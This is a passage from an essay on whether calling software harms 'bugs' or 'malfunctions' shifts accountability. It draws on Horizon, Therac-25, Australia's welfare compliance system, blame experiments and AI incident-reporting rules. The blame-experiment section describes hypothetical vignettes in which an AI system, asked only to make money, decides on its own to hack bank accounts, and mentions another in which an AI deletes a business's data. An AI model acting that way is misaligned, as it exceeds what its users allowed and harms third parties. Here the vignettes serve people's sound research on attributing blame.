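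Horizon could have met that description and still been a poor basis for a prosecution. Suppose 10,000 branches each draw up 12 accounts a year, and bugs create a false shortfall in one account in 2,000. Horizon would be right 99.95% of the time but would still produce 60 false shortfalls a year. If theft or carelessness caused another 60, half of the shortfalls investigated would be false. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to any rare error. A low error rate across all accounts doesn't show what caused a particular shortfall, just as Robodebt's low rate of complaints didn't show that its debts were right.

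Henderson Chambers reported that the judge found Horizon "not remotely robust" from 2000 to 2010 and "slightly more robust" after that, with a further improvement from 2017. He also concluded that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. An internal Post Office paper, *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), conceded that, apart from his view of the current system, the Post Office had "lost on virtually every point".

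The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* reports more than 1,000 people prosecuted and more than 10,000 seeking redress.

Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of its final report on 8 July 2025. The volume covers the human impact and compensation, but it also includes findings about what Post Office staff knew. Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) quoted him as finding that some senior people had known of bugs in the older version of Horizon but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reported that he was also satisfied that both senior and less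 senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. The second finding is milder because it would also cover people who were careless but did not know.

### The Therac-25

Long before Horizon, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited denied a fatal software fault in its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, which killed at least three of them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in 1993.

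The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a far stronger beam, with a metal target in its path. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software did not register the correction and fired the strong beam without the target in place. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54".

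The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault and told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. After a second accident there, the hospital's physicist and the operator practised entering the data quickly until they could produce the error whenever they wanted.

This was a coding error, but the software of an earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same kind of error and hurt no one, because separate hardware blocked the beam when the settings were unsafe. The manufacturer left that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Blaming the deaths on a bug is therefore correct but incomplete, because they also depended on the decision to remove the hardware.

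### An Australian system with bugs and an outdated rule

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, contained coding errors and a rule that had become unlawful. People on unemployment benefits must do things like attend appointments and apply for jobs. Someone who gets five demerits in six months enters the "penalty zone" if an official then assesses them as able to meet the requirements. In this zone, they lose one week's payment for the first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, the government cancels the payment, and they must wait four weeks and apply again. A largely automated computer system runs the scheme for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR). Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides whether people in the penalty zone have an excuse.

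In DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025), Natalie James, then head of the department, distinguished "IT defects" from cancellations that might have been legally invalid. The table combines her figures with details from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The first three rows cover the problems she classed as IT defects.

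| What the system did | People affected | When it stopped | Who found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two errors kept people in the penalty zone too long | 1,165 | August to September 2023 | The department's IT staff found the first in 2020; routine checks in 2023 found that people had lost money |
| The repair of those errors kept other people in the zone after officials had removed a demerit | 73 | April 2024 | Routine checks |
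| People entered the zone before officials had finished assessing them | 88 | June 2024 | Compliance and IT staff |
| Payments ended without anyone considering whether they should | 964 | July 2024 | Outside lawyers |

The fault in the last row arose after a change in the law. Until April 2022, the law said that the government "must" reduce or cancel the payment of someone who had persistently failed to meet requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate even if the person had no excuse. A penalty might be inappropriate, for example, if the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. Nobody updated the software, so it still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no excuse, as it had done since 2018.

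In this case the software followed its specification, but the specification had become unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman traced this to a misunderstanding inside DEWR. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting on it as "critically important". DEWR replied that the amendment was meant to support existing practice, and Services Australia appears to have raised no further concerns.

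Testing didn't reveal the problem either. Before each release, DEWR tested whether the code matched its business rules, but the Ombudsman found no assurance that these tests compared the system with the law. Services Australia had a check for decisions without a basis in legislation, but it was based on the assumption that the automation was lawful. The outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR received draft advice on it in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman criticised DEWR for leaving jobseekers to bear the risk in the meantime.

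Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) classed only one of the first three rows as a new technical mistake, although all three look like ordinary malfunctions. The government had hired Deloitte to review the system, and DEWR gave the firm 120 documents and access to the code. Deloitte called the term "IT defect" imprecise. It attributed the errors in the first and third rows to design flaws from 2018, when the system's builders had translated policy into software badly, and said the code was "functioning as originally designed". The new mistake was the failed repair, which affected 73 people.

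Deloitte judged the software against the system's design, which is one possible specification. But a legal instrument already barred officials from treating someone as a persistent offender before the assessment. Under that instrument, the software malfunctioned when it put 88 people in the penalty zone early. The instrument is the better standard here because the design was supposed to implement it. Deloitte's dating of the first row is also open to question, since the Ombudsman linked one of the two errors to a policy change in December 2020.

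In its *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* (2025), DEWR acknowledged press reports of concerns about the citations in Deloitte's longer report. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that a corrected version replaced the report in February 2026. This is a reason for caution, but the main finding does not rest on Deloitte alone, because DEWR told the Ombudsman that neither the original system nor the 2022 changes had adequately translated law and policy into software.

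A fifth problem came to light in September 2024. People whose payments were suspended had 28 days to get back in touch before losing them altogether. The system counted from the notice of their failure instead of the notice telling them to reconnect, which gave them two days too few. This is the same kind of mistake as "the program counts from the wrong date" in the heating-allowance example. Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, gave an estimate of about 310,000 people put at risk of cancellation, far more than from all the other problems together. DEWR ordered a pause in these cancellations, but errors in its own procedures let 45 more go through.

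Journalists did not always distinguish between the problems. InnovationAus' *Govt's employment tech raises legal doubts* described the department's technology as "bug riddled". Garbutt-Young, in *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*, held an IT system "responsible for hundreds of unlawful cancellations". Those cancellations affected the 964 people in the last row of the table, for whom the software had applied the old rule correctly.

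The distinction affected repayment. By February 2025 DEWR had repaid about 1,280 of the 1,326 people affected by the IT defects. By December 2025 it had repaid 604 of the 964 whose payments it had cancelled unlawfully, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). One likely reason is that the department could recalculate when someone should have left the penalty zone, but not a judgement that no official had made. The Ombudsman found the department's approach unfair because people had to find old information to support further claims, although the error was the government's. First Nations people made up 46% of this group, compared with an average of 16% of those using the employment service.

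James's successor, Duggan (2026), promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that humans would be involved in key decisions where the law requires discretion. DEWR (2026) resumed cancellations under the 28-day rule on 26 October 2026 and expects to resume the remaining penalties in early 2027.

### Telling a malfunction from a specification fault

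In many cases, investigators can tell whether the software malfunctioned by applying the written rules to one person's records by hand and comparing the result with the system's. At Dalmellington, the manual check shows one delivery of £8,000, which doesn't match Horizon's record, so Horizon malfunctioned. For a jobseeker who lost her payment in 2023 for persistent failures, DEWR's business rules give the same result as the software, so investigators can find the error only by comparing those rules with the Act.

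For comparisons like these, an investigator needs the written rules, a record of what the system did and some independent knowledge of what happened. A subpostmaster could count her cash, but she couldn't see how Horizon had arrived at its total. A jobseeker whose payment stopped could read the word "may" in the published Act, but had no way of knowing that the official had never considered whether to stop it.

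The institutions had much better access to evidence. Fujitsu had its error log, and DEWR had its code, its business rules and, from March 2024, draft legal advice. The Post Office and the officials behind Robodebt had legal advice too. In each case, the organisation that held evidence that would have helped the people affected stood to lose money or reputation by releasing it. The subpostmasters had to sue before they could see Fujitsu's error log, and even then the Post Office resisted handing it over. The Tyler hospital was an exception because it had the machine and staff who could test it.

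## Whether calling a harm a bug moves responsibility

The organisation behind a harmful system usually holds the evidence about what went wrong, so for months or years the public may have little information except what people call the problem. Boris Johnson blamed England's exam grades on a "mutant algorithm", while Alan Tudge said the Robodebt system was working. Writers on computer ethics have long worried that blaming bugs or algorithms protects the people who decided what a system should do. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum made an early version of this argument in a 1996 essay that described four barriers to accountability.

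### Four barriers to accountability

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) restated Nissenbaum's essay a quarter of a century later, with Nissenbaum as a co-author. Her essay had started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that people are to blame for a harm if something they did helped to cause it and was also faulty, for example careless. Accountable people step forward to answer for such harms. Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability all make it harder to tell who should step forward, or easier for those people not to.

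The problem of "many hands" is that when many people contribute to a system, it is hard to tell who caused a harm. Often nobody in a software organisation is responsible for every decision. Separate teams write the parts of a program, which depends on other companies' software and runs on hardware that may have its own faults. The person nearest to an accident may have had little to do with the decision behind it. In the Therac-25 overdoses, an operator corrected a typing mistake quickly, but the manufacturer had left out the hardware that would have blocked the beam.

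Calling a harm a bug obscures whether anyone was at fault. Nissenbaum used the word for errors of modelling, design and coding, and complained that people in computing treated them as "natural hazards of any substantial system". If nobody could have prevented an error, making it wasn't careless, and the harm looks like bad luck. But errors that were once unavoidable can become avoidable. Once programmers have a tool that finds a certain mistake, leaving it in the code starts to look negligent.

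Blaming the computer obscures the people involved. When a computer takes over a person's job, people tend to treat it as the wrongdoer and look no further. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Even people who understand programs do it. Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students and found that 83% attributed decision-making or intentions to computers, and 21% (six students) consistently held computers morally responsible for errors.

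The remaining barrier, ownership without liability, applies even when everyone knows who is to blame. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products, but disclaim liability for harm in the licences that customers must accept.

Only two of these barriers, bugs and blaming the computer, depend much on how people describe a harm. The other two come from how companies organise their work and write their contracts, so more careful language would not remove them.

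Peter Szolovits responded to the essay in a comment in the same issue of the journal (Szolovits (1996), in *Sources of error and accountability in computer systems*). Later writers have disputed both her diagnosis and her remedies. She wanted the industry to adopt an explicit standard of care and courts to impose strict liability, which makes producers pay for harm even when nobody has proved them careless. *Opening the sources of accountability*, a *First Monday* article on open-source software, accepts the standard of care but rejects strict liability as unjust for software.

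### The barriers in machine learning

Cooper and colleagues argued that machine learning has raised all four barriers. Many more hands are involved, because one group may collect the data, another choose the type of model, another train many versions and pick the best, and another monitor it in use. Developers often start from a model that a different company trained for general purposes. A bias can enter with the data and grow when developers choose between versions. They thought such harms were difficult but possible to trace.

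It has become harder to tell when calling an error a bug is an excuse. In 1996, a programmer who called an error inevitable could be making a transparent excuse, but a statistical model will make some errors. Suppose a model for detecting tumours is right 94% of the time, as its developers promised. It will get 600 of 10,000 scans wrong while performing as expected. The developers can say that no particular error was anyone's fault, but somebody decided that 94% was good enough for use on patients and can be asked to defend that decision.

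In a footnote, Cooper and colleagues pointed out that a developer can avoid answering a complaint by alternating between two seemingly opposite excuses. If a patient objects that good overall accuracy does not justify missing her tumour, the developer can call her result a bug. If she replies that it can't be a bug because the model makes no more errors than expected, the developer can say that the model behaved according to its specification.

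Developers can also blame harms on chance. Training usually involves shuffling the data, and the same data in a different order can produce a model that behaves differently. A developer may then attribute a missed tumour to randomness, even though they chose the training method and decided how much to test the model. Makers of partly automated machines can also blame the user. Tesla, for example, has blamed drivers for accidents involving its Autopilot system.

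Unfair discrimination is their example of a case where people have lowered a barrier to accountability. Many researchers expected developers to find and correct discriminatory results, and designed training methods for doing so, when they could have dismissed the results as bugs or as an unavoidable property of statistics. This shift in the profession's expectations changed what counted as an excuse.

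### An argument in four premises

The worry about malfunction talk can be put more exactly as an argument:

1. Calling a harm a malfunction places its cause in a departure from the specification.
2. Inquiry and repair then go to whoever built or runs the system.
3. The people who wrote or approved the specification therefore answer for less.
4. In the cases at issue, the specification caused the harm.

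If all four are true, calling these harms malfunctions helps the people whose decisions caused them.

A 2021 editorial in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine came close to this argument about the English exam grades. It said that the algorithm had done "exactly what it was told to do" and that blaming it had let the people responsible keep their positions. That is only partly right. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary who had given the instruction, did stay, and Roger Taylor, the chair of Ofqual, stayed for a time. But senior officials did face consequences, as Ofqual's chief regulator and the education department's top civil servant both left.

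### Whether "bug" means a coding mistake

One objection to the opening premise, that calling a harm a bug directs attention to the code, is that Nissenbaum herself counts design errors as bugs. Engineers' standard vocabulary also allows a fault to lie in the specification. Someone who calls income averaging a bug in Robodebt may therefore mean that the rule was wrong, not the code that applied it.

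Part of the reply is that listeners can't tell which meaning a speaker intends. Specialists also differ in how they use such words. *Mechanistic miscomputation* (2014), a philosophical reply to Fresco and Primiero, argues that a correctly functioning computing mechanism does not miscompute merely because its programmer made an error. "Malfunction" also suggests a departure from the design more strongly than "bug" does.

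But the broad meaning of "bug" can also excuse people, by suggesting that they could not have known. *Opening the sources of accountability* separates two sorts of bug. In one, everyone agrees what the software should do and it does something else, as when a program gradually uses up a computer's memory. In the other, the designers' model of the world has left something out, as when an American early-warning system mistook radar reflections from the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack. The article argues that people should be held less accountable for omissions like this, because no laboratory test can reproduce the whole world.

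The same article quotes the computer scientist Brian Smith on a chain of instructions. The people want peace, the president takes this to mean a strong defence, officials take that to mean nuclear weapons, and eventually a technician writes a program to tell two volts from four. Smith asked whose intention decides whether the program is correct. Everyone in such a chain can follow their instructions, and the result can still be far from what the people wanted.

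Leniency is reasonable in the moon case if nobody had thought of the moon. It makes much less sense for Robodebt or the exam grades, because officials had described the main weakness of each method in writing beforehand. In both, as in the moon case, the model didn't match the world, so calling them bugs in Nissenbaum's broad sense would correctly locate the error. But it would mislead readers about what people knew.

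A weaker version of the premise therefore holds. Calling a harm a malfunction or a bug suggests either that the system departed from its specification or that nobody foresaw the result, and both were largely false in the exam and Robodebt cases.

### Calling a system broken in order to stop it

The claim about inquiry and repair faces more awkward counterexamples, because victims and their supporters often say that a system is broken. The subpostmasters said that Horizon had bugs. Their lawsuit, and the public inquiry that followed, led to findings against senior people at the Post Office as well as findings of faults in Fujitsu's software. Contrary to what the argument predicts, talk of bugs moved the investigation from local branches to the Post Office's senior management.

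The subpostmasters were right, and an organisation that denies a real malfunction deserves considerable blame. Robodebt's opponents also described that system as malfunctioning, though it was mostly following its rules. They were trying to stop the debt notices, not to protect ministers.

Events in Australia support the premise about repair better than the one about inquiry. The department improved its letters and website but kept averaging the income of people who did not answer. Each repair was worthwhile, but the department could make all of them without asking whether the averaging rule was lawful.

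The premise matters less in England because the builder and the author were partly the same. Ofqual wrote the rules and directed the exam boards that ran them, so an inquiry into the algorithm was bound to reach its designers. But it could have stopped there, without reaching the minister's instruction to keep national results similar to earlier years.

Some people doubt that directing attention to the machine is bad. Masley wrote in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that we can watch computers constantly and change them at will, which would be wrong to do to people. A driver who runs over a cat can speed away, but a self-driving taxi has cameras, a company's name on its side and an owner that fears bad publicity. Masley sees social punishment as a clumsy way to improve behaviour and reprogramming as a more effective one.

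This argument is persuasive when the owner agrees that the behaviour is wrong. The taxi company gains nothing from hitting cats, so it has reason to reprogram its cars. The Australian government had no such reason to reprogram Robodebt, which it expected to recover A$4 billion. A reader of Masley's essay argued that holding someone accountable can also mean getting an explanation of a decision. An engineer could have explained Robodebt's averaging in a minute, but not why officials had adopted it despite legal advice, which was the explanation people needed.

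### Whether the authors of a rule answer for less

The argument depends most on its claim that the people who wrote the specification are held less responsible when a harm is called a bug, and this claim also faces the most objections. One objection is that blame is not a fixed quantity, so a programmer's guilt does not make a minister innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher John Ladd: "one person's being responsible does not entail that other persons are not also responsible".

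Calling a harm a bug does not reduce the moral responsibility of the people who approved the rule, but it can reduce how much they are held to account. A parliamentary committee has only a few hours with each witness, and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. If they use that time and space to examine whether the code was faulty, they have less left to examine who approved the rule.

Another objection is that the public often blames ministers whatever they say. Johnson's phrase did not stop MPs from questioning Williamson, and the Dutch cabinet resigned although some accounts gave the tax authority's model a much larger part in the scandal than it had played. These are fair examples, but ministers can be blamed without bearing the consequences, as happened with Williamson, who kept his post.

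The most damaging objection is that officials also avoid responsibility by saying the system works. Ministers said this about Robodebt, which went on raising debts by averaging people's income for almost three more years. The Post Office said it about Horizon, and Ofqual's chair said it about the exam grades. In these cases, insisting that the system worked protected people from blame at least as much as any talk of malfunction did.

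This undermines the advice people usually draw from the argument, which is to say that systems worked as designed rather than that they malfunctioned. A spokesman who follows that advice may be no more forthcoming than before. The premise could still be true, because calling a harm a malfunction could reduce accountability even if saying the system worked as designed does too.

A minister can shield a system's rules from criticism by saying either that the system broke or that it is working. Both descriptions imply that the rules were sound, and differ only on whether the machine followed them. Comparing the rules with the law or with the system's purpose would expose their faults, but neither description prompts that comparison.

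Whether anyone makes that comparison seems to depend heavily on who has the power to demand documents. Cooper and colleagues adopted the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, a body that can question the actor, judge the answers and possibly impose sanctions. The Royal Commission was such a forum for Robodebt, as were the High Court and then the public inquiry for Horizon. These bodies found out what had happened despite years of misleading descriptions. The descriptions may still have delayed the findings, since a government has less reason to set up an inquiry when people believe the official description.

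### Whether the specification caused the harm

The last premise is true of only some systems. The specification caused most of the harm in the English exam grades and in Robodebt, but Horizon's false shortfalls came from real bugs. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework had both kinds of fault, and much of the harm in the Dutch scandal did not involve the model.

Critics who know this argument can make the opposite mistake and assume the specification is at fault before checking for a malfunction. Suppose that in 2005 a sympathetic writer had told a subpostmaster that systems like Horizon do what their designers specify, and that she should examine the Post Office's contract rather than its software. The contract was worth examining, since it made her pay for shortfalls, but her best defence in court was that the software was wrong. The writer's assumption would have harmed her, just as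 assuming a malfunction harmed people with Robodebt debts.

### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Some critics go further and reject talk of failure altogether. They quote the British management theorist Stafford Beer, who held that "the purpose of a system is what it does". By that reasoning, Robodebt's purpose was to bill people for money they did not owe, whatever ministers said it was for.

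The phrase is useful advice for an observer. Managers nearly always describe their aims favourably, so results are better evidence. In 2017, someone who examined a few dozen Robodebt debts would have understood the scheme better than someone who relied only on the government's statements. The phrase also makes it harder to dismiss every false debt as an isolated error.

The slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" is wrong as a claim about purpose. Systems fall short of their aims and have side effects that the people running them don't want. In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander criticised the slogan with a series of counterexamples, including a hospital that cures two thirds of its cancer patients. Nobody would conclude that the hospital's purpose is to cure only two thirds.

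A defender can answer that the phrase should apply only to effects that those in charge know about and could stop, but allow to continue. That excludes the hospital, which can't cure everyone, but it still doesn't establish a purpose. In the heating-allowance example, a director who keeps the ten-day rule after reading the clerk's warning tolerates the harm to hospital patients without wanting it.

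This distinction affects what officials can be held accountable for. The misfeasance claim in the Robodebt lawsuit, for example, depended on what officials knew or recklessly ignored. Averaging affected a casual worker the same way in 2016 and 2018, so applying Beer's phrase leads to the same verdict for both years, even though officials knew more in 2018.

Saying that Robodebt's purpose was to issue false debts can even help the officials accused. They can truthfully deny wanting false debts without answering the better-supported charge that they tolerated them. People can make this claim, or call Robodebt a malfunction, without reading any of the officials' memos. The first makes officials look more malicious than the evidence allows, and the second makes them look too innocent.

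### Who responds after an AI incident

The premise about a specification's authors is partly empirical, and one way to test it is to see who responds after real incidents. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly news reports. It held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports when they downloaded it in March 2025. Since 2023, its editors had been tagging official responses from the organisations that developed or deployed the systems.

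The editors had tagged 163 reports from 48 incidents, but only five of the reports were official acknowledgements of the kind sought. Many of the rest recorded what victims, campaigners and legislators had said. Others contained statements that journalists or regulators had asked for, and these often blamed someone else. Two companies, for example, pointed to others without claiming a malfunction. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing articles under the names of invented authors, its publisher said that an outside supplier had assured it that people wrote them. When a model for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson for the developer said that customers could have adapted it to their own practice.

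Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organisation developed and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with tagged responses. The developer and deployer were both unknown in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with responses. Most incidents with unknown makers involved deepfakes, and the responses came from other people angry that nobody could be held to account.

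Describing a product as unfinished occasionally directed blame at the company for selling it and at regulators for permitting the sale. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, one report asked why the company was allowed to offer a system that it admitted was "a beta and not a fully-tested product".

Richards and colleagues did not compare incidents by whether people called them malfunctions, so their study bears only indirectly on the argument. Their database could not easily support that comparison, because five official responses are too few to divide into groups and the incidents come mainly from English-language news that a small number of volunteers chose to submit. The study does suggest that companies usually avoid answering for incidents by saying nothing, and the words used to describe an incident do not explain that silence.

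### Experiments on blame

Experiments can separate causes that are mixed together in real incidents. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments with British and American participants recruited online. Each participant read a short story in which a person and an AI system contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants then rated the person and the AI system from 0 to 100 on how much each caused the loss, deserved blame and could have foreseen it.

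The first study had 50 participants. In its story, a user tells the AI to make money, and the AI decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. The average gap between the two ratings was 0.66 times the standard deviation of that gap across participants, a medium to large effect by the usual conventions.

The second study gave each of about 160 people one of three versions, which differed in how much the user had decided. The fifth study, with 160 people, repeated two of the versions but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out.

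| What the story said | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| User asked only for money | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
| User ordered the hacking, AI described as two components | 48 and 50 | 93 |
| User asked only for money, AI described as two components | 70 and 79 | 28 |

Participants put more blame on whoever had chosen the harmful act. When told plainly that the user had ordered the hacking, most blamed the user more than the AI, and the difference was large (effect size 0.96). When the user had asked only for money, participants blamed the AI more (effect size 0.48). This counts against the fear that people always blame the machine rather than the person behind it.

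A third study, again with 160 people, swapped the roles. A human who hacked the accounts on an AI's orders got a blame rating of about 87, compared with 47 for an AI that obeyed a human. Following instructions excuses a machine much more than it excuses a person. If this carries over to public systems, saying that "the software did what officials told it to do" should increase the blame on officials, at least among people who know which officials gave the instructions.

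The last row of the table is the closest these experiments come to testing word choice. The events were much the same as in the second row, but the story described the machine in more detail, and the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. People had not been asked to divide a fixed amount of blame. The added detail made no such difference when the user had ordered the hacking. Describing a machine in more detail may therefore reduce blame for someone who contributed to the harm indirectly, as ministers often do.

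Adding a person to the story had a similar effect. The fourth study included a developer who had failed to carry out safety tests or had ignored their results. Ratings of the AI hardly changed, but ratings of the user fell, most clearly when the user had asked only for money. The user's ratings fell even though this version also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised. This complicates Ladd's point about shared responsibility. Logically, one person's guilt doesn't change another's, but participants seem to have judged people partly by comparison with each other. A minister might gain more by blaming a contractor than by blaming an algorithm.

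*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) also found a sign that blame for machines and blame for people can rise together. When participants explained their judgements of harmful AI systems, some said that a system had only acted as programmed. Participants who emphasised the machine's agency blamed its developers more, while those who thought it pointless to blame machines tended to blame developers less. These are correlations, and some people may just be readier to blame everyone, but the results do not fit the idea that blaming a computer necessarily reduces blame for its developers.

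The shielding does appear for some people when they can no longer assign fault to the machine. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two accidents each, such as an AI system deleting a business's data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. Thirty-six percent gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

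In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors all started by assigning 10% of the responsibility to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the AI's share goes to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| The victim and the user take more than that | 25% | 30% | 45% |

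The company failed to absorb the AI's whole share in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%). This test is demanding because it counts the middle row as a shift of blame. Against a baseline of proportional growth, fault shifted towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgements (27%), and only 13 of those shifted any to the victim. The 27% does not subtract cases in which other jurors gave the company more than its proportional share.

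Nguyen and colleagues therefore give some support to Nissenbaum's claim that blaming the computer is a barrier to accountability, and add that a victim may end up with part of the blame. However, all the jurors read the same descriptions, which included no malfunction. The experiment shows where blame goes after people have placed it on a machine, but not what leads them to place it there.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, varied the language used to describe AI. They analysed answers from 718 Americans who read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of the versions used words that attribute human qualities to the software, such as "how they think", while the others used plainer terms, such as "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the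 developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms.

The human-sounding language made little or no difference to these rankings. One of the rewrites also made the company the subject of the sentence, as many critics of malfunction talk recommend. One version said that recommendation systems strongly influence what people buy, and the other said that companies use the systems to do it. This change did not noticeably affect how people ranked developers.

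That result is weaker evidence because nothing else changed the rankings either. A further 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, which made them much more negative about its effect on society. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The factor was about 147,000 in favour of an effect on views about society, but 4.8 and 3.3 in favour of no effect on the responsibility assigned to users and developers respectively. The language may not matter, or the rankings may be too settled to change in one sitting or too crude to register a change.

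None of these experiments compared people told that a system had malfunctioned with people told that it had followed its rules. A direct test would not be hard to design. Participants would all read about the same woman with a false welfare debt. Each would then read one of three statements from a minister, saying that the system had malfunctioned, that it was working, or that it had applied a rule the minister approved. They would rate how much they blamed the minister, the department and the software supplier, and say whom an inquiry should question first.

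It would need more people than most of the groups in Carro and Lagnado, which ran from about 50 to just over 80. In their first study, ratings of the user's blame had a standard deviation of about 35 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 35² / 10² ≈ 192

participants, or nearly 600 for the three groups. The third statement also gives readers a fact that the other two leave out, namely who approved the rule. To separate the effect of the word from the effect of that fact, the experimenters would have to tell half of the readers in every group about the approval. If "malfunction" lowers the minister's blame only among readers who have not been told, publishing the name of whoever approved a rule would do more for accountability than correcting the vocabulary.

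## How incident definitions and liability law use the idea of malfunction

Some laws use the word "malfunction" to define which harms a company must report, and others use it to decide how much an injured person must prove to get compensation. In reporting rules, a narrow reading of the word can leave out harms that a system caused by following its specification. In liability law, the word mostly helps the injured person.

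### What counts as an incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines AI incidents broadly. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an AI incident is an event in which "the development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, property, communities, the environment or legally protected rights.

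The word "use" covers systems that follow their specifications, since using a system can cause harm even when it does not malfunction. Perset and Aranda counted financial loss as harm to property and psychological harm as harm to health, so a false welfare debt could be both kinds of harm.

A harm counts as an AI incident only if it comes from an AI system. The OECD and the EU both define such a system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output, and a recital to the EU's AI Act excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging and Ofqual's formula probably fall outside both definitions for this reason. Harm is therefore less likely to count as an AI incident the more completely officials have written down what the system must do.

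The AI Act's definition is narrower than the OECD's. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a "serious incident", which it defines as "an incident or malfunctioning" that leads to one of four serious harms. The harms are similar to the OECD's, but the definition omits the word "use", and the Act does not define "incident".

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as a deviation in performance that nobody planned or programmed. It describes a malfunction as a function "not performing as intended", or a failure to reach the performance that the provider promised in its technical documentation. Both descriptions depend on what the provider planned, so neither would apply to a system that harmed people exactly as its provider had planned.

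The Commission's examples suggest a broader reading. They include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region. Neither example requires the exclusion to have been an accident. A company's lawyer could cite the definition against a regulator who relied on these examples, but the regulator would have the better argument. One of the four harms is a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and it would be odd to exempt a company from reporting discrimination that it had planned.

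EU rules on medical devices avoid this problem. Under those rules, an incident includes inadequate information from the manufacturer and "any undesirable side-effect", and a device that works as designed can have either. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents by their effects. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar definition from the AI Incident Database, which covers any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated".

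The choice of reading determines whether a provider has a reporting deadline. Under the AI Act, a provider has 15 days to report after learning of a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted or the breach of rights is widespread across the EU. It must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the cause. A provider that believes its system worked as planned might do neither. These duties do not yet apply in practice because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

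### What a report has to contain

Even under the OECD's broad definition, a completed report may not show whether a system followed its specification. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 reporting items, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory item is the AI system's relationship to the incident, with options that include direct cause, contributing factor, human error and failure to comply with legal frameworks.

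The option for failure to comply with legal frameworks would suit an unlawful rule. The natural choice for a lawful but unfair rule would be "direct cause", as it would be for a coding error. No item covers who approved the system's rules, and naming the organisation that developed or deployed the system is optional, so an investigator could receive a complete report and still not know whom to question.

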